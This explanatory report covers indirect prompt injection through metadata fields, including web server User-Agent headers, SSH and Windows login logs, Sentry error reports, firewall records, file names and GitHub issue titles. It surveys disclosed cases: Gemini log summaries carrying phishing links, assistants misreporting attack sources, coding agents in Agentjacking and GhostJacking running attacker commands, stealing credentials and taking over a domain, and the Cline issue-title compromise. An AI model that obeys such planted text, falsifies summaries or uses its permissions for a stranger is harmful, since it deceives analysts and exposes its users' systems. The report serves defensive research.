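# Metadata fields as a route for instructions into language model prompts

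## How does text in a metadata field end up in a prompt?

A metadata field is text that software records alongside content or events, such as a file name, the title of a bug report, the browser name sent with a web request, or a line in a server's log. For decades, other programs sorted or counted this text, and administrators occasionally read it to solve a problem. Since about 2023, companies have also been giving it to language models, for instance to summarise a night's security alerts. Many metadata fields are attacker-writable, meaning that an outsider can set the text with few or no permissions. An outsider can therefore add text to the prompt of a company's AI assistant without interacting with the assistant directly, and the assistant may treat that text as a request.

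### Instructions and data in one text

A prompt is all the text a language model receives for one response. The user usually writes only a small part of it, and an application adds the rest. The application starts with the developer's standing instructions, called the "system prompt", then adds the user's question and any data needed to answer it, such as an email or rows from a database. The code for this is often little more than a template with gaps to fill, like a mail-merge letter.

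In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system. The developer instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the application adds each candidate's CV to the prompt as data. The model may follow an instruction that a candidate has written into the CV.

Ordinary software can prevent this kind of mix-up by sending a database command and its values separately (a "parameterised query"), so that the database engine cannot interpret a value as a command, whatever the value contains. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a similar problem in old telephone networks, which carried control signals and voices on the same line, so that whistling into a handset could affect the switch. Signaling System 7, a standard from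 the 1980s, prevented this by moving the control commands to a separate channel.

A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. According to David C, it has no internal distinction between the two and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

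Developers try to separate the parts of a prompt with role tags, special markers that label each stretch of text as system instructions, user request, the model's own reasoning or tool output (what comes back from a search or a database). Training teaches the model to give these roles different authority. The model should use tool output to inform its answer, but not follow instructions in it. *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on building this separation into a model's architecture, measures how well models maintain it, using 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. The experimenters insert an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the data and compare the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it is in the instructions and ignores it when it is in the data.

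That test looks at behaviour. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked at whether the labels hold inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages of web text wrapped in different role tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 percent. With no tags at all the figure was 83 percent, and when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text it was 85 percent again. The label made almost no difference, and the style of the passage nearly all of it. (This was one conversation in one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though they report the same pattern in others.)

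Models do not obey every instruction they read. When Ye and colleagues planted ordinary commands in a web page, most of the models they tested followed them in 2 percent of attempts or fewer, though the worst did so in 26 percent. They attribute this to models having learned to recognise familiar attacks, which is a weaker protection than identifying where text came from. As evidence, they cite human testers whose attacks succeed close to 100 percent of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low failure rate on known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

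Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for an attack in which a model follows instructions that someone has placed in data it reads. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They argued that when an application fetches outside text to help a model answer, an attacker without access to the application can still put instructions in text that the application will later fetch. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own, with results that included data theft and falsified summaries. They compared processing untrusted text with a model to executing untrusted code.

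The delivery routes on their list were mainly web pages, social media posts, code repositories, emails and documents. Nearly all of these are content, meaning text written for people to read. Text in a metadata field reaches a model by a longer route that is harder to notice.

### One request, followed to the model

Suppose someone uses a home-made browser to visit a small railway's website. The browser's maker has named it PondSkater and added a comment, "built for slow trains". The browser sends the name and comment with every request, in a header named User-Agent.

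The web server is the first to receive the text, here in the User-Agent header. The HTTP standard that the RFC Editor published in 2022 describes this header as information about the requesting software, useful for tracing compatibility problems and compiling statistics on browser use. It contains a product name, usually with a version, and optional comments. Senders are supposed to leave out advertising and needless detail, but compliance is up to them, and the standard allows for one browser posing as another. The University of Cambridge's *Access logs*, a set of course notes on web servers, adds that on most browsers the value "can be trivially changed". So anyone who can reach the site can write this text, and at this stage only the server software reads it. Little information about the text's origin has been lost yet, because the server can identify exactly which bytes arrived over the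 open connection, even if it can't identify who sent them.

Then the server writes a log line. In the "combined" format that Apache's *Log Files*, the manual page for a widely used web server, sets out, the server copies the User-Agent header into the log between quotation marks. Our visitor asked for a page that no longer exists, so the line might look like this:

```
203.0.113.7 - - [03/Dec/2026:09:14:22 +0000] "GET /timetable HTTP/1.1" 404 196 "-" "PondSkater/2.1 (built for slow trains)"
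```

The server supplied the time, the status code (404, page not found), the size of the reply and the network address, which may belong to a proxy rather than the visitor's machine. The visitor supplied the requested path and the browser name, and could have supplied a referrer, the address of the page they came from. The line doesn't mark which fields came from the visitor, so a reader has to know the format to tell. Apache also warns that logs may contain text straight from the client "without escaping", and tells administrators to consider the consequences before giving anyone write access to the log directory. A visitor doesn't need write access to put a phrase of their choice in the file, where the administrators and programs that open it will find the phrase.

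A collector program now sends the line to a log store, a searchable database that gathers records from many machines. Security teams usually have a specialised one called a SIEM (security information and event management). The store splits the line into named fields and puts the browser name under something like `user_agent`. Only the collector's account can add records, but engineers, analysts and dashboards across the company can read them. The server's own measurement in `status` is stored in the same table as the stranger's text in `user_agent`. The field names help readers tell what each value is supposed to describe, but not who wrote it.

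Later that morning an engineer asks the company's AI assistant why visitors are getting errors. The assistant makes a tool call, a request that ordinary software carries out on its behalf, and the store returns the morning's failed requests, including PondSkater's. An outsider can control only the metadata value in the reply, not the query or the rest of the reply. But that value now appears to come from the company, because the result comes from its own database over an internal connection opened with its own credentials. The query may also return only some of the columns, and if it leaves out the network address, the result no longer contains any direct trace of an outside sender.

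The application then fits the result into its prompt template, which only its developer can edit. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a study of security assistants that read logs, took as their simplest case a design that flattens each record into pairs of names and values and joins them into the user message:

```
status=404 uri=/timetable user_agent=PondSkater/2.1 (built for slow trains)
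```

The quotation marks have gone, so a reader can only infer where the browser name ends. The text has also moved into the user's message, the part of the prompt that has the engineer's own authority behind it. More careful designs exist. Another version in the same study wraps each field in named tags and warns the model that the values are untrusted, and the results of an agent's tool calls normally arrive under the tool role. (An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by running commands or changing records.)

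Finally, the model receives a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the engineer's question and the remark about slow trains. The engineer will read the answer but quite possibly never the prompt. Only the word `user_agent` and an equals sign indicate where the remark came from. A capable model can guess that a visitor's browser probably supplied it, because its training data included thousands of User-Agent strings, but that guess is based on text that an outsider partly wrote. The remark does no harm here because it contains no request. If it had contained one, only the model's judgement could have kept that request from affecting the answer. If the answer goes into a ticket that another assistant reads next week, even the field name may be missing.

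In security, provenance is a record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. In this example, that record became less complete at each step, and it is hard to say which program was at fault. Engineers can use taint analysis, which marks untrusted data in a program and follows it, to look for such routes in advance.

### The privilege gap

The term "low privilege" can mislead because it describes only the access needed to write the field, while the assistant that reads the field has many permissions. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who can only send traffic to a public service, with no password, no access to the internal network and no way to alter the logs after collection. The assistant can at least read the company's security records, and it may also be able to open tickets, look up customers or run commands.

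The harm the gap allows depends on those permissions. Pandey and Bhujang deliberately gave their assistant no tools, but note that a misleading summary can still delay the containment of an attack or lead an analyst not to escalate it. For an assistant with tools, David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them. Real incidents have involved log entries, error reports, file names and issue titles.

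The pattern resembles stored cross-site scripting, in which an outsider leaves code in a field, a site stores it, and the code later runs in the browser of whoever opens the page. MITRE's *CWE-79*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists the visitor log among the trusted stores that can hold such code. OWASP's *Testing for Stored Cross site scripting (OTG-INPVAL-002)* notes that the attack is particularly dangerous where users with high privileges view the stored text. Encoding prevents most cross-site scripting by turning the text into a form that a browser displays but does not run. This defence does not carry over to language models, because a model has to understand the text to report on it.

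The assistant resembles a compiler described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The compiler, which ran at a timesharing company, had permission to write usage statistics into its own system directory. It also wrote debugging output to any file a user named. When a user named the billing file, which was in that directory, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was for the program to present a specific permission, called a "capability", with each request, so that debugging output could go only where the user had a right to send it.

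David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, since the remedy that works for a compiler does not work inside a model, and he advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. He likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read PondSkater's log line would have only the privileges of an anonymous visitor, which are almost none, and could not restart the server or block an address. The rule seems right for security, but it rules out much of what a company would want from an agent that handles incidents.

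### Which fields, and who sees them

The table gives the ordinary case for eight kinds of field. The exceptions are many.

| Field | Usual writer | Usual reader | Does a person normally see the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrer (the page a visitor came from) | The visitor's browser | Web server, analytics software | Rarely, and mostly as totals |
| User agent (browser name) | The visitor's browser | Web server, analytics and security software | Rarely |
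| File name | Whoever creates or uploads the file | Upload software, colleagues | Yes, though displays often cut long names short |
| EXIF tag (details stored inside an image file) | Camera or photo editor | Photo libraries, image-processing software | Seldom, unless they open a details panel |
| Log message | A program, often with a visitor's input filled in | Log store, engineers | Only when something breaks |
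| Issue title | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | Maintainers, sorting software | Yes |
| Form entry | A visitor or customer | Database, sales or support staff | Usually, perhaps days later |
| Form label | The owner of the website | Visitors, screen readers, browsing agents | Usually, but some labels exist only for screen readers |

In the form label example, unlike the others, the website is the outsider and the visitor's own assistant is at risk. The issue title is close to ordinary content, since people write it for other people, who look at it.

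Log fields are the metadata fields least like a web page or document. Pandey and Bhujang observe that to attack through a document, someone has to get text into something the victim will later fetch. To attack through a log, someone only has to send traffic, because the log records it, and a single request can carry both an intrusion and text meant to explain it away. A person can close a suspicious web page, but a security assistant can't skip every suspicious log entry, because its job is to examine them.

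People are also less likely to notice instructions in metadata. Someone reading a report will probably notice a sentence that addresses a machine, but few people look at headers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues (2026) searched pages from 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. About 70 percent of what they found was in parts that a browser does not display, such as headers, comments and metadata.

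Metadata may also have been recorded years before a language model reads it. MITRE advises developers to check every part of a web request, including fields that no page currently shows, because a future developer may start using them. A team that connects a language model to a ten-year-old log store starts using such fields. Whoever chose which headers to record was most likely thinking about disk space and browser statistics, and had no reason to consider how a model might respond to text in them.

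Metadata fields are in one way easier to defend than body text, because most are short and many have an expected format. A status code is a three-digit number, and a User-Agent header should look like a list of products and versions. A program can reject or trim a value that doesn't fit, which it couldn't do with the paragraphs of a report. But some fields still allow free text, since User-Agent permits comments and an issue title is entirely plain language.

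## What has happened when AI assistants read logs and error reports?

Between March 2025 and August 2026, security researchers published four accounts of AI assistants following instructions in logs or error reports. The assistants gave misleading answers in the 2025 tests, while agents in the 2026 tests ran commands and took over a company's internet domain. The researchers sent the instructions themselves, mostly to systems they had set up, although Tenet Security also counted agents at real companies. One company separately found a forged error report of this kind in its live monitoring, and it is not clear who sent it.

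### A browser name in Google's cloud logs

Google's AI assistant Gemini Cloud Assist can explain log entries to people who maintain websites hosted on Google Cloud. Liv Matan, a researcher at the security company Tenable, found that it worked from the raw log text, some of which comes from website visitors. He wondered whether a visitor could use that text to give the assistant instructions.

Tenable's *The Trifecta*, an account of three flaws in Gemini products, describes a test of Gemini's log summaries. Tenable set up a small web service as the victim and sent it a request with instructions in the User-Agent header. Google's logging system stored the header, as it would for any visitor. Tenable then opened the log viewer, as the victim's administrator might, and asked Gemini about the entry. Gemini's summary included the attacker's message and a phishing link that looked like part of Google's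 own explanation. The link led to a page for stealing the administrator's password.

Even if the administrator hadn't selected the affected entry, Gemini could fetch it to answer a general question, such as what had run most recently or why some users were having trouble. The log viewer showed the attacker's text only to someone who expanded a section called "Additional prompt details".

Anyone could send the header without a password, and Tenable listed ten Google Cloud services that could receive it from the public internet. An attacker could have sent the same text to many companies without knowing which used the assistant.

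Tenable also described a more serious attack that it did not carry out. Gemini had permission to query a company's inventory of cloud resources, so an instruction in a log might have made it look up weaknesses in the company's access settings and put them in a link. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible", but it demonstrated only phishing through logs. It did demonstrate the theft of private data through two other Gemini features, one that personalised answers from a user's search history and one that fetched web pages.

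Google acknowledged the report on the day it arrived, 19 December 2024, and told Tenable on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Tenable's advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rates the flaw as medium. According to Tenable, Google stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries, so the reader now sees the web address beside the link text that would have hidden it. This makes phishing harder and would also hinder the untested attack, which needed somebody to click. It does not prevent a visitor's text from changing what the summary says. Google may have made other changes that it did not describe to Tenable. Tenable also reports that Gemini already refused some requests when it detected signs of prompt injection.

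In *Read Between The Logs* (2025), a conference talk, Matan reported that he had also tried Azure Copilot, a similar Microsoft product, and that it did not yet seem mature enough to be susceptible. Any protection this gave users would not last as the product improved.

### Wrong addresses in security summaries

A single wrong fact in an assistant's output is harder to notice than a phishing link. In September 2025 a consultant at SpiderLabs, a research team then at the security company Trustwave and now at LevelBlue, tested this kind of harm. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three small assistants that he built to summarise logs for security analysts, each with a different, unnamed model.

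He gave one assistant a web server's log in which the User-Agent header contained an instruction to misreport where the request had come from. The assistant gave the false network address in its summary and did not mention the change. The same thing happened when he moved the instruction to the requested URL, which the visitor also supplies.

Another assistant read the log of SSH, a service for controlling a computer remotely. An attacker without an account can write to this log through the user name field of a failed login, because SSH records whatever name a person tries. This assistant also reported the false address.

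The remaining test used Windows, which also records failed logins. The consultant put instructions in the user name and domain fields, and the model's summary listed a computer in the payroll department as the source of the attempt. The model then added recommendations of its own, including checking that computer's address for signs of a recent compromise. In a real company, an analyst who followed this advice would have examined a harmless computer while the attack continued elsewhere.

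These results show that the attack can work, but not how often, because the consultant published only one answer for each set-up. Measuring a success rate takes controlled experiments, such as those of Pandey and Bhujang. The consultant's prompts asked for a summary without warning that the logs might contain an outsider's instructions, and he did not test any commercial security product. His assistants had no tools, so the worst they could produce was a wrong summary.

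LevelBlue at first withheld the Windows test while it talked to the vendor. Its 2026 follow-up, *Scenario 3*, named the vendor as Microsoft. The consultant had read that Windows user names could have at most 20 characters, but he found that the log kept 120 characters in each of the two fields, which left plenty of room for an instruction. He told Microsoft in case it had overlooked this. Microsoft's security team decided the issue did not meet its published threshold for immediate servicing, and LevelBlue reports no fix.

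There is a reasonable case for Microsoft's decision. Windows had correctly recorded a failed login, including the name somebody typed, and the consultant's own assistant had summarized that record falsely. A strict length limit would have left less room for instructions, but it would also have removed evidence, since an investigator may want to know exactly what an intruder tried. However, companies connect language models to these logs, and each company would have to notice the problem on its own.

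### Why Sentry and Datadog accept reports from strangers

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. If a button on a shop's website stops working in some visitors' browsers, the shop's own server may have no record of the fault. The shop therefore adds a small program to its web pages that sends Sentry a report whenever something fails. The report contains metadata fields such as the error message, the browser version and tags.

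Sentry needs to know which customer each report belongs to, so the program sends a key called a DSN (Data Source Name). The browser has to send this key, so it must be in the page, and anyone who opens the page can copy it. Sentry designed the key with this in mind, so it allows its holder to submit reports but not to read any. Datadog, a company that monitors servers and applications, has public "client tokens" for the same purpose.

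*Emerging threats*, an analysis by the document software company Nutrient, explains why a more secret key would not help much. If the website gave each browser a key for signing its reports, an attacker could copy that key too. A service can check which website a report claims to come from, but an attacker can get around the check by sending a report from a script outside the browser. Many monitoring services also have to accept reports from a wide range of devices. According to Nutrient, the conventional view was that a stranger with a write-only key could do nothing worse than submit more logs.

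That was a reasonable view while engineers were the only readers. Sentry can now also be connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for linking language models to outside tools and data. A developer can ask a coding agent to fix the latest errors, and the agent retrieves the reports from Sentry, looks through the code and runs whatever commands it needs.

### Agentjacking

On 9 June 2026 the start-up Tenet Security described an attack on this arrangement in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) and named it "Agentjacking". Its researchers used a public key to send Sentry a false error report. According to The Hacker News (2026), the instructions were in the report's message field and in the names of its context entries, which normally describe the circumstances of an error. When a developer asked an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent retrieved the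 report through MCP, mistook the instructions for Sentry's advice on fixing the error, and ran a command with the developer's permissions.

The command downloaded and started a program that Tenet Security had written for the test. A developer's computer typically holds passwords and access keys for many other systems. Tenet lists cloud keys, code-hosting tokens and the addresses of private repositories among the things an attacker could reach. Propelex, another security vendor, writes that Tenet's program confirmed it could access such credentials and sent back only limited information.

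Gemini Cloud Assist could mislead an administrator, but the administrator still had to click the link. A coding agent with command-line access can do the damage itself. Sentry's MCP connection only supplied the text, and the agent's other permissions made the attack possible.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, three widely used coding agents, and that agents ran the command even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most models rarely followed ordinary commands on a web page. The difference makes sense because Tenet's report resembled advice from a tool the developer had chosen. The developer had also just asked the agent to solve the error described in the report, so running a suggested repair was close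 to what the agent was supposed to do.

### What Tenet counted

News coverage of Agentjacking repeated three figures, often in one sentence, but they measure different things.

Using public sources, Tenet found 2,388 organisations with a valid key that would accept false reports. A large number is unsurprising, since the keys are public by design. A stranger could send a report to any of these organisations, but the attack can work only if the organisation also uses a coding agent, connects it to Sentry and lets it run commands. The figure does not measure how many organisations meet those conditions.

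The second figure is the number of agents that acted on a false report, which was more than 100. TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's Barak Sternberg, says these agents belonged to more than 100 organisations, one worth about 250 billion dollars. This count is the strongest of the three figures because Tenet's program could report back only if something had run it. It suggests that the necessary combination of permissions is fairly common.

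The success rate of 85 percent is the hardest to interpret. The Hacker News says it came from tests against more than 100 organisations. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026), an article on an AI-written news site, attributes it to Claude Code alone and treats the 100 agents as a separate result from several rounds of testing. That article is a weak source, but its version makes more sense, because an outsider who sends a false report to a company can see when an agent runs the program but can't normally see when an agent reads the report and refuses, or when no agent reads it. Tenet could have calculated a rate from agents that it ran itself, or from companies that shared their records. If it counted only what it could observe from outside, it couldn't have calculated a proper rate, because it wouldn't have known how many agents had read the report.

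Propelex describes the organisations as "consenting", which would solve part of this problem, but Tenet's own summary describes "controlled testing" and does not mention consent. The 85 percent is therefore best read as evidence that a well-made report often worked on the agents Tenet tested in mid-2026, not as an estimate of how many companies would fall victim.

Tenet also sells protection against this kind of attack. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the company raised 6 million dollars to launch a product that predicts and blocks harmful actions by agents. The entry is dated 17 June, eight days after the Agentjacking post, and a Tenet sales sheet uses the attack's name to promote the product. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with Tenet's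 statement that the only place left to catch the attack is "at the agent's runtime", which is where its product operates. Nutrient recommends several cheaper measures, such as keeping real passwords away from agents, blocking unexpected outgoing connections and checking any command that comes from an error report before an agent runs it.

### Sentry's answer

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text. Enterprise DNA says Sentry declined because the key is public on purpose, and Hyrax (2026) adds that Sentry pointed to the protective software that model vendors run around their models. These accounts of Sentry's position appear to come from Tenet.

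Sentry is right about the key. It can't distinguish a real browser from someone imitating one, and if it stopped accepting reports from strangers, it would miss errors in their browsers. Tenet's post partly supports Sentry. Tenet blames a "critical architectural flaw" in how Sentry's report intake and its MCP connection work together, but also calls the inability to separate data from instructions "a limitation of the models themselves". If the models are at fault, the same attack would work through any tool that shows an agent text from outsiders, and a fix at Sentry would protect only Sentry's customers.

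Sentry's answer that it cannot prevent the problem is a weaker reason for not changing its MCP connection than for not changing the key. Sentry cannot control what strangers write, but it can decide how the connection presents their text to an agent. According to The Hacker News, the false report looked identical to content from Sentry's own template. Sentry could mark the fields that outsiders can write and make sure that nothing in them looks like its own advice. Nutrient similarly asks makers of monitoring tools to indicate clearly where each field came from and which fields users control. Marking would not stop every attack, since agents in Tenet's tests disregarded warnings about untrusted data.

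The filter is of little use against a new attacker because it matches a piece of text that Sentry has already seen, and the attacker can write a different one.

### A forged report in a live system

On 3 June 2026, the day Tenet contacted Sentry, Nutrient's engineers began to see an unfamiliar alert in their own Sentry project. It described a configuration problem and included an instruction to run a diagnostic program. An engineer searched the web for the error and found nothing, which seemed strange for a real fault. He asked the coding agent he was already using to look into the alert. According to Nutrient, the agent identified the program as a suspicious imitation of a genuine Sentry package and told him not to run it.

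Nutrient's security team analysed the program without running it. The program would have sent the computer's environment variables, stored values that often include passwords and access keys, to an outside server. It also checked which AI coding tools were present. The attacker could write to the message and the event's tags, and worded the tags as though they gave an AI agent permission to act. Nutrient reported the program to npm, the public library that distributed it, informed Sentry, and published signs that other companies could use to recognise it.

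This may have been part of Tenet's research, although it looks like the first real attack of its kind. The program labelled its network traffic with Tenet's name and the words "responsible disclosure". Nutrient considers the label a fake meant to make the traffic seem harmless, but Propelex writes that the program in Tenet's own campaign also sent its results under responsible-disclosure headers. The timing also fits Tenet, because the alert appeared six days before Tenet published anything, when few outsiders would have had a reason to imitate Tenet.

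There is also evidence that Tenet did not send the report. Propelex describes Tenet's program as returning limited information, whereas the one Nutrient examined would have sent every environment variable. Neither company appears to have settled the question publicly. If Tenet did send the report, at least one company in its "controlled" testing did not know it was taking part and spent time on a security investigation as a result. If somebody else sent it, attackers were using the method before Tenet announced it.

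Whoever was responsible, the agent refused. Conditions favoured a refusal, because the engineer was suspicious and asked about the command, whereas the developers in Tenet's scenario only ask the agent to resolve the error. But the case does contradict the claim in the title of Tenet's post that "Nothing Catches It". A sender would also not see a failure of this kind and could not include it in a success rate.

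### Blocked requests and GhostJacking

In August 2026 Tenet presented a second version of the attack, called "GhostJacking", at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. This version used the security and monitoring records of Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and offers them a web application firewall, which inspects each request and blocks those that look like attacks.

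SC Media describes the Cloudflare version. The attacker deliberately sends a request that the firewall will block, with instructions for an AI agent in its User-Agent header. The website never receives the request, but the firewall records it, including the header. An agent reads that record when a user asks it to review errors.

The firewall worked as intended and protected the web server. But administrators need a record of blocked requests to find out who is attacking them and whether the firewall has been turning away genuine customers. The User-Agent header is useful for both, so removing it from the record would protect the agent but leave the administrators with less information. There is also little reason for the firewall to check for English sentences addressed to a language model, since they can't harm a web server.

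Having a request blocked may even help the attacker. A busy website receives far more ordinary requests than anyone will examine, so text in one of them could go unread for years. A blocked request goes onto a much shorter list meant for review.

SecurityWeek reports, from Tenet's account, that the agent took over a domain on Cloudflare, which can let an attacker redirect a company's website and email. On Datadog, it ran code and stole cloud credentials. On Sentry, one AI system vouched for the attacker to another. When assistants pass text to each other, as happened on Sentry, the one receiving it may have no sign that a statement originally came from a stranger.

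PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* states that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests. They show what agents with broad permissions can do in a suitable set-up, but no victim is publicly known. It is unclear whether Cloudflare, Datadog or Sentry has changed anything in response.

Most of the figures published with the announcement show how widely the three services are used. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports Tenet's figures that 42 percent of Fortune 500 companies use Cloudflare, 48 percent use Datadog, and four million developers use Sentry. A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed only if it also has an agent that reads the firewall's records and is allowed to change important settings. ThreatCluster's *GhostJacking* (2026), a collection of news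 summaries, gives a success rate of 90 percent against agents such as Claude Code, but does not include the number of attempts or the agents' permissions.

Limiting the agent's permissions is also the most obvious fix. An agent can review blocked requests without being able to change where a company's email goes, and whoever sets it up decides whether to give it both abilities.

Companies are unlikely to stop using models for this work. In October 2026, Cloudflare (2026) described a service in which its own AI agents analyse security alerts for customers. Ordinary software collects the evidence, the models interpret it, and human analysts receive their recommendations. Misleading text in a header would therefore have to get past an analyst before it could affect a customer's settings. The SpiderLabs tests suggest that it could, because an analyst who reads only a summary may not notice that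 an address in it is wrong.

### Referrers

An outsider can write the referrer header (spelled "Referer" in HTTP) as easily as the User-Agent header, and an assistant that reads whole log lines will often receive both. In the web server log that LevelBlue published, the instruction was in the User-Agent field, and the referrer field next to it was empty.

None of these disclosures documents an instruction reaching a model through the referrer field. The SpiderLabs test worked with both the browser name and the requested address, so there is no obvious technical reason why it would have failed with the referrer.

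Web analytics software, which counts a site's visitors, is a somewhat different route because its reports mostly show totals, such as how many people arrived from each of the twenty most common sources. If an assistant receives only such a table, it will not see a referrer that one visitor sent once. An attacker could send the same value many times to move it up the list, or wait for a user to ask about unusual sources of traffic. The route exists wherever an analytics product gives a model the text of individual referrers, but the sources cited here contain no case of anyone using it.

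## What has happened when AI assistants read file names and issue titles?

AI coding tools read file names and the titles of bug reports, both of which outsiders can often write. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that a file name could steer the assistants in three code editors. An issue title was also probably the first step towards an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline. Users downloaded that release about 4,000 times. The company behind Cline confirms that an issue title could have led to the release, but only outside researchers say that one did.

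### File names in three code editors

A programmer who asks an assistant for help rarely says which files matter, and a project can hold far more text than fits in a prompt. Code editors therefore often give the model a list of the project's files and folders so that it can work out which to open. Whoever wrote the project chose those names, and that person is often a stranger, because programmers routinely download other people's repositories (a project's files and their history, usually kept on a site such as GitHub).

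Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a test on GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant inside Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code. The name of one file was a request to AI assistants to open it, and the longer instructions inside led the assistant to run a program that sent data from the computer to an outside website. This happened even if the user only said hello, because the list of files went into the prompt whatever the user typed. A file name has little room for instructions, but if an agent can open files, the name only has to tell it where to find more.

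The attack did not work on every attempt. Tenable attributes this to the randomness of model output or to other protections, and gives no success rate. Copilot also asked the user to approve some of the actions. Tenable doubts this helps much, since people using an agent may approve requests quickly, and running a set-up program is normal in a new project. An attacker could plant fewer files, but then the victim had to approve more actions.

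Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a similar file name that led the assistant built into Windsurf, another editor, to send information about the user and the project to an outside web page. Windsurf's tool for reading web pages could run without the user's approval. The flaw, CVE-2025-36730, has a severity score of 4.6 out of 10. In September 2025 Tenable suggested that Windsurf ask for approval before using the tool, but Windsurf had not released a fix when the advisory came out on 14 October.

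The Eclipse Foundation's *Indirect Prompt Injection via Adversarial Workspace File and Directory Names* describes the same weakness in Theia, the foundation's open-source editor. Before version 1.71.0, Theia's AI chat put file and directory names in the prompt without distinguishing them from system instructions. Combined with other chat features, this could leak data through an image in the chat window or run commands through a project's task settings. The foundation rated the possible harm to the user's system as high, whereas Tenable rated Windsurf's as low. Both attacks started the same way, so the difference probably comes from what each assistant could do after the injection.

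### Does trusting a folder include its file names?

When a user opens a new folder, Visual Studio Code and Windsurf show a dialogue asking whether they trust the people who wrote its files. Microsoft told Tenable in October 2025 that it would not fix Copilot's behaviour because it fitted the intended design of this "workspace trust" feature and was not a security vulnerability. Windsurf also believed that the dialogue partly solved the problem.

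Tenable answered that Windsurf turns off its AI chat if the user declines to trust the folder, which "effectively prevents AI coding assistant from functioning as an AI coding assistant". A user who wants any help from the assistant therefore has to trust everything in the folder, including the file names.

Microsoft has a point, because someone who trusts a folder will often run the code in it, and that code could do anything that the file name made the assistant do. But programmers also open folders to find out whether the code is safe, and an assistant would be useful for checking. In addition, the user is asked about trust when the folder is new, while a shared project may gain files from other people every day. Tenable's suggestion of an approval step for the risky tool fits the problem better, because it applies when data would leave the computer.

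A trust dialogue also doesn't protect users if the assistant's risky features stay available whatever they answer. In Theia, the chat features that made the attacks possible were available even in folders the user had not trusted.

### From an issue title to Cline's publishing keys

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose makers say it has been installed five million times. Its users report bugs by opening issues on GitHub. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added an AI agent to triage these issues, which meant sorting them and writing a first reply. GitHub started the agent whenever somebody opened an issue, so an attacker could start it by opening one. In Agentjacking, a developer first had to ask for help with an error.

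Khan (2026) published the set-up in *Clinejection*. The prompt described the agent's job, then listed the new issue's number, title and author, with the title copied in unchanged. The agent, a version of Claude, could edit files, browse the web and run any shell command. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) later called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

On 4 December, seventeen days before Cline added its agent, the security company Aikido warned about this pattern. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described workflows (GitHub's name for automated jobs) that put issue titles and other outside text in the prompts of agents with powerful tools. One of these workflows was in the repository for Google's Gemini CLI, and Google fixed it within four days of Aikido's report.

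Security researcher Adnan Khan found Cline's flaw in late December. He tested it on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the command in the issue title every time, though he does not say how many attempts he made.

The triage job was a poor target by itself because it could read the code but not change it, and the only valuable secret directly within reach was a key for Anthropic's service. However, GitHub keeps a cache of files for each repository that jobs reuse to save time, and the triage job shared its cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who could run a program in the triage job could leave altered files in the cache for the nightly job to load. The nightly job's publishing keys also worked for the main product, because the extension marketplaces tie a key to the publisher and Cline used one npm package for both versions.

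The triage job could read code and edit issues, permissions that would have sounded harmless to a reviewer. Only the first step of the attack needed the language model. The later steps used techniques that already worked against ordinary build systems.

### Forty days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the AI workflows within 30 minutes.

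Cline then tried to replace its publishing keys, but it deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one working. The company had checked npm's management page, which showed no active keys, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline keys. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all of them.

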